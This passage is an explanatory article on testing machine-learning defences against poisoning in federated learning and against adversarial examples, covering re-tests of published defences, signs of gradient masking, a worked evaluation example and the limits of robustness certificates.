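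The second defence, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. It made no mistakes on digits or clothing, but it missed every malicious client on FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's real handwriting. Khan and colleagues also wrote an adaptive attack, in which malicious clients send roughly what the server predicts plus a small harmful change. In one test of this attack on digits, FLDetector removed 45% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones.

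FedRecover, the third, repairs a poisoned model after the server has identified the attackers. It stores all the updates from the original training and uses them to estimate what honest clients would have sent. On digits, an attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover brought it back to 91%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy remained 11 and 19 points below its original level after the repair. Slow training also made the repair look more valuable than it was. With federated averaging, the same attack lowered accuracy on digits only from 98% to 96%, which left little to repair.

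Overall accuracy can be misleading even when the attack is strong. Khan and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class had ten times as many training pictures as each of the others. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, but the average accuracy per class was 27%.

Large systems present the opposite problem, because a useless defence can pass a test. In a test with more than 300,000 users of the website Stack Overflow, plain averaging lost no accuracy when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious, so any reasonable aggregation rule would have looked robust. But Shejwalkar and colleagues had measured some damage on other datasets when 0.01% of clients were malicious, so a developer can't assume that a low share of attackers is harmless.

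### Why crude attacks sometimes do better

Khan and colleagues count random noise and reversed updates among the weak attacks, yet both were among the most damaging in the FLPoison benchmark. The benchmark's settings explain much of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues averaged each attack's results over 17 defences, several of which don't use a median or similar statistic to stop a very large change. The ALIE attack's tiny shift also put it at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10.

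The distribution of the data matters even more. The table shows average accuracy across the defences on handwritten digits, with FedSGD.

| Attack | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Random noise | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| Reversed updates | 51.5% | 42.3% |
| ALIE | 88.7% | 31.6% |
| MinMax | 87.2% | 27.6% |

ALIE and MinMax rely on differences between honest clients to disguise malicious updates. A developer who tests a defence only against disguised attacks on evenly distributed data, or only against random noise on unevenly distributed data, will overestimate how well it works. The test should include both kinds of attack.

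### Thirteen defences that failed a second test

Weak attacks are also the main problem in tests of evasion defences, though the weakness is harder to spot. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke or weakened all of them. The inventors of most of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks. The new attacks used only known techniques and were usually simpler. The table shows four of the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

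| Defence | How it works | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy in re-test | Main fault in the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Passes on only the largest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on gradients that the defence had made useless |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Drops random pixels and rebuilds the picture | About 50% | 32% | Did not average over the random draws |
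| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other pictures and averages the answers | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged several failed attacks instead of averaging the gradients at each step |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Has a separate detector for each class | 55% | 37% | Pursued a goal that did not guarantee a wrong answer |

The last fault was in the goal of the inventors' attack, which tried to raise the highest score of any wrong class. Raising every class's score by the same amount achieves that goal but leaves the answer unchanged. The re-test instead targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the most successful result.

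Two of the four defences either reduced robustness or added little. Adversarial training alone gives the network used in ME-Net more than 40% robust accuracy, but adding ME-Net lowers this to 32%. The combination had been trained against the same weak attack that was later used to test it. Mixup inference added only 1.4 percentage points to its network's robust accuracy, which was 42.5% without it.

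Researchers tend to test complicated defences with complicated attacks, which are more likely to contain errors. The inventors of one detector tested it with an attack that combined four goals, but their version of PGD left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. Two versions of the attack whose success rates normally differ by a few points succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, which was a clue that something was wrong. A simpler attack on the same detector reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and was never detected.

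No standard set of attacks can replace this work. AutoAttack's inventors had tested it on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that the hand-made attacks defeated completely. It also can't be applied directly to many defences that reject suspicious inputs. For any fixed attack, somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

### Signs of gradient masking

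Some warning signs show up in ordinary test results. Athalye and colleagues, who exposed gradient masking in seven defences in 2018, listed five:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds more often than one that does.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
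- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Each of these means the gradient attack has missed something it should have found. For instance, an attacker with no limit on changes to an image can replace a cat with a dog, so any accuracy that remains comes from a weakness in the attack. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that more attack steps should also raise the success rate. The rate should eventually level off, and a test that stops before then is too short.

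*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports all five checks for its own defence. Accuracy was 76.8% under one step of PGD, 44.8% under 40 steps, and 70.1% under attacks transferred from another network. As the budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, accuracy fell to 26.6%, 14.7% and 8.1%, and it reached 0% at a much larger budget. On pictures where PGD failed, 100,000 random changes to each picture also caused no errors.

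The defence passed the checks, but AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 39.4%, more than five points below the PGD result, so passing doesn't guarantee that the first figure is correct. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes another warning sign, a very large gap between the results of a reasonable one-step attack and a much stronger one, because it suggests that the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide. The 37-point gap here looks suspicious, although a single step of PGD may use only part of the budget.

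### A test procedure with an invented example

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a long checklist for testing evasion defences. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the best defences fail at least one. The steps below combine their advice with lessons from federated learning.

In an invented example, a supplier sells a system that sorts photographs of parcels into ten classes. Two hundred warehouses trained the model by federated learning, and a filter rounds the colour values in each photograph before passing it to the model. The supplier claims 80% accuracy under attack.

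1. Fix the threat model. "Under attack" could mean almost anything. The developer decides that the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, wants any wrong answer, and knows both the model and the filter. Up to ten warehouses may also send malicious updates during training. A defence may keep a secret, such as a key, but Carlini and colleagues accept this only if the developer can easily replace the secret and attackers can't extract it through queries.
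2. Measure the undefended model. Without the filter, it classifies 94% of clean pictures correctly and 0% under PGD. If it had resisted PGD, the developer would have had to suspect the attack or the data before giving any credit to the filter.
3. Measure the cost on clean pictures. With the filter, clean accuracy is 90%, which means 400 more errors in every 10,000 ordinary pictures. If the filter rejected suspicious pictures, the developer would also have to count the harmless ones it turned away.
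4. Run standard attacks. PGD with 40 steps leaves accuracy at 80%, exactly as the supplier claimed. AutoAttack, which doesn't rely only on gradients, leaves it at 58%.
5. Check for gradient masking. A one-step attack leaves accuracy at 66%, so it does more damage than 40 steps. With no limit on the change, PGD still leaves 31%. The rounding is the obvious suspect.
6. Attack the whole system adaptively. The developer runs each picture through the real filter but computes the gradient as if the filter did nothing. Accuracy falls to 21%. Doubling the number of steps brings it to 20%, and doubling it again changes nothing, so more of the same attack is unlikely to help.
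7. Vary the data and the attacker's share. The supplier had given every warehouse the same mix of parcels. When the developer retrains the model on the real, uneven mix, accuracy under the adaptive attack is 17%. With two malicious warehouses it is 14%, and with ten it is 9%.
8. Report the worst case, picture by picture. With ten malicious warehouses, a second adaptive attack leaves accuracy at 12%, but only 6% of the pictures survive both attacks. The developer reports 6%, along with the result for the worst-affected warehouse.

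The last step matters because an attacker can choose whichever method works on each picture. If one attack works on half of the pictures and another works on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 0% against an attacker who tries both.

The developer should also compare the result with the best simple alternative. If an adversarially trained network scored 35% in the same test, the filter would not be worth using, whatever its score under PGD.

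A test of a poisoning defence should use an adaptive attacker that can plan over many rounds. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), Xie, Fang and Gong showed that PoisonedFL, an attack that pushes the model in a consistent direction across rounds, broke eight federated learning defences. They then designed new defences against it and adapted the attack to break those too. Tests of backdoor defences should report the attack success rate.

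### What a certificate settles

The 6% in the example is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, however thorough the attacks are, because a better attack might lower it. A certificate provides a lower limit. Suppose a different system is certified to answer correctly on 35% of test pictures, and the best attack tried within the same budget leaves its accuracy at 50%. Its true robust accuracy on the test pictures is between 35% and 50%. A wide gap means the proof is too cautious, the attack is too weak, or both.

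A valid certificate ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks within its stated limits. But Carlini and colleagues point out that certificates usually cover only a specific set of inputs, while the developer cares about inputs that haven't arrived yet. Randomized smoothing and voting ensembles partly avoid this problem because they can compute a certificate for each new input.

A certificate's stated limits also have to match the threat. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) counts Ghiasi and colleagues' spoofed certificates as a break of certified defences, but those attacks went beyond the certified radius, so the proof still holds. A certificate against ten poisoned samples gives no protection against evasion, and a certificate against evasion can hold even if the training data was poisoned. A developer with a certified system still needs to test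 it against attacks the certificate doesn't cover.
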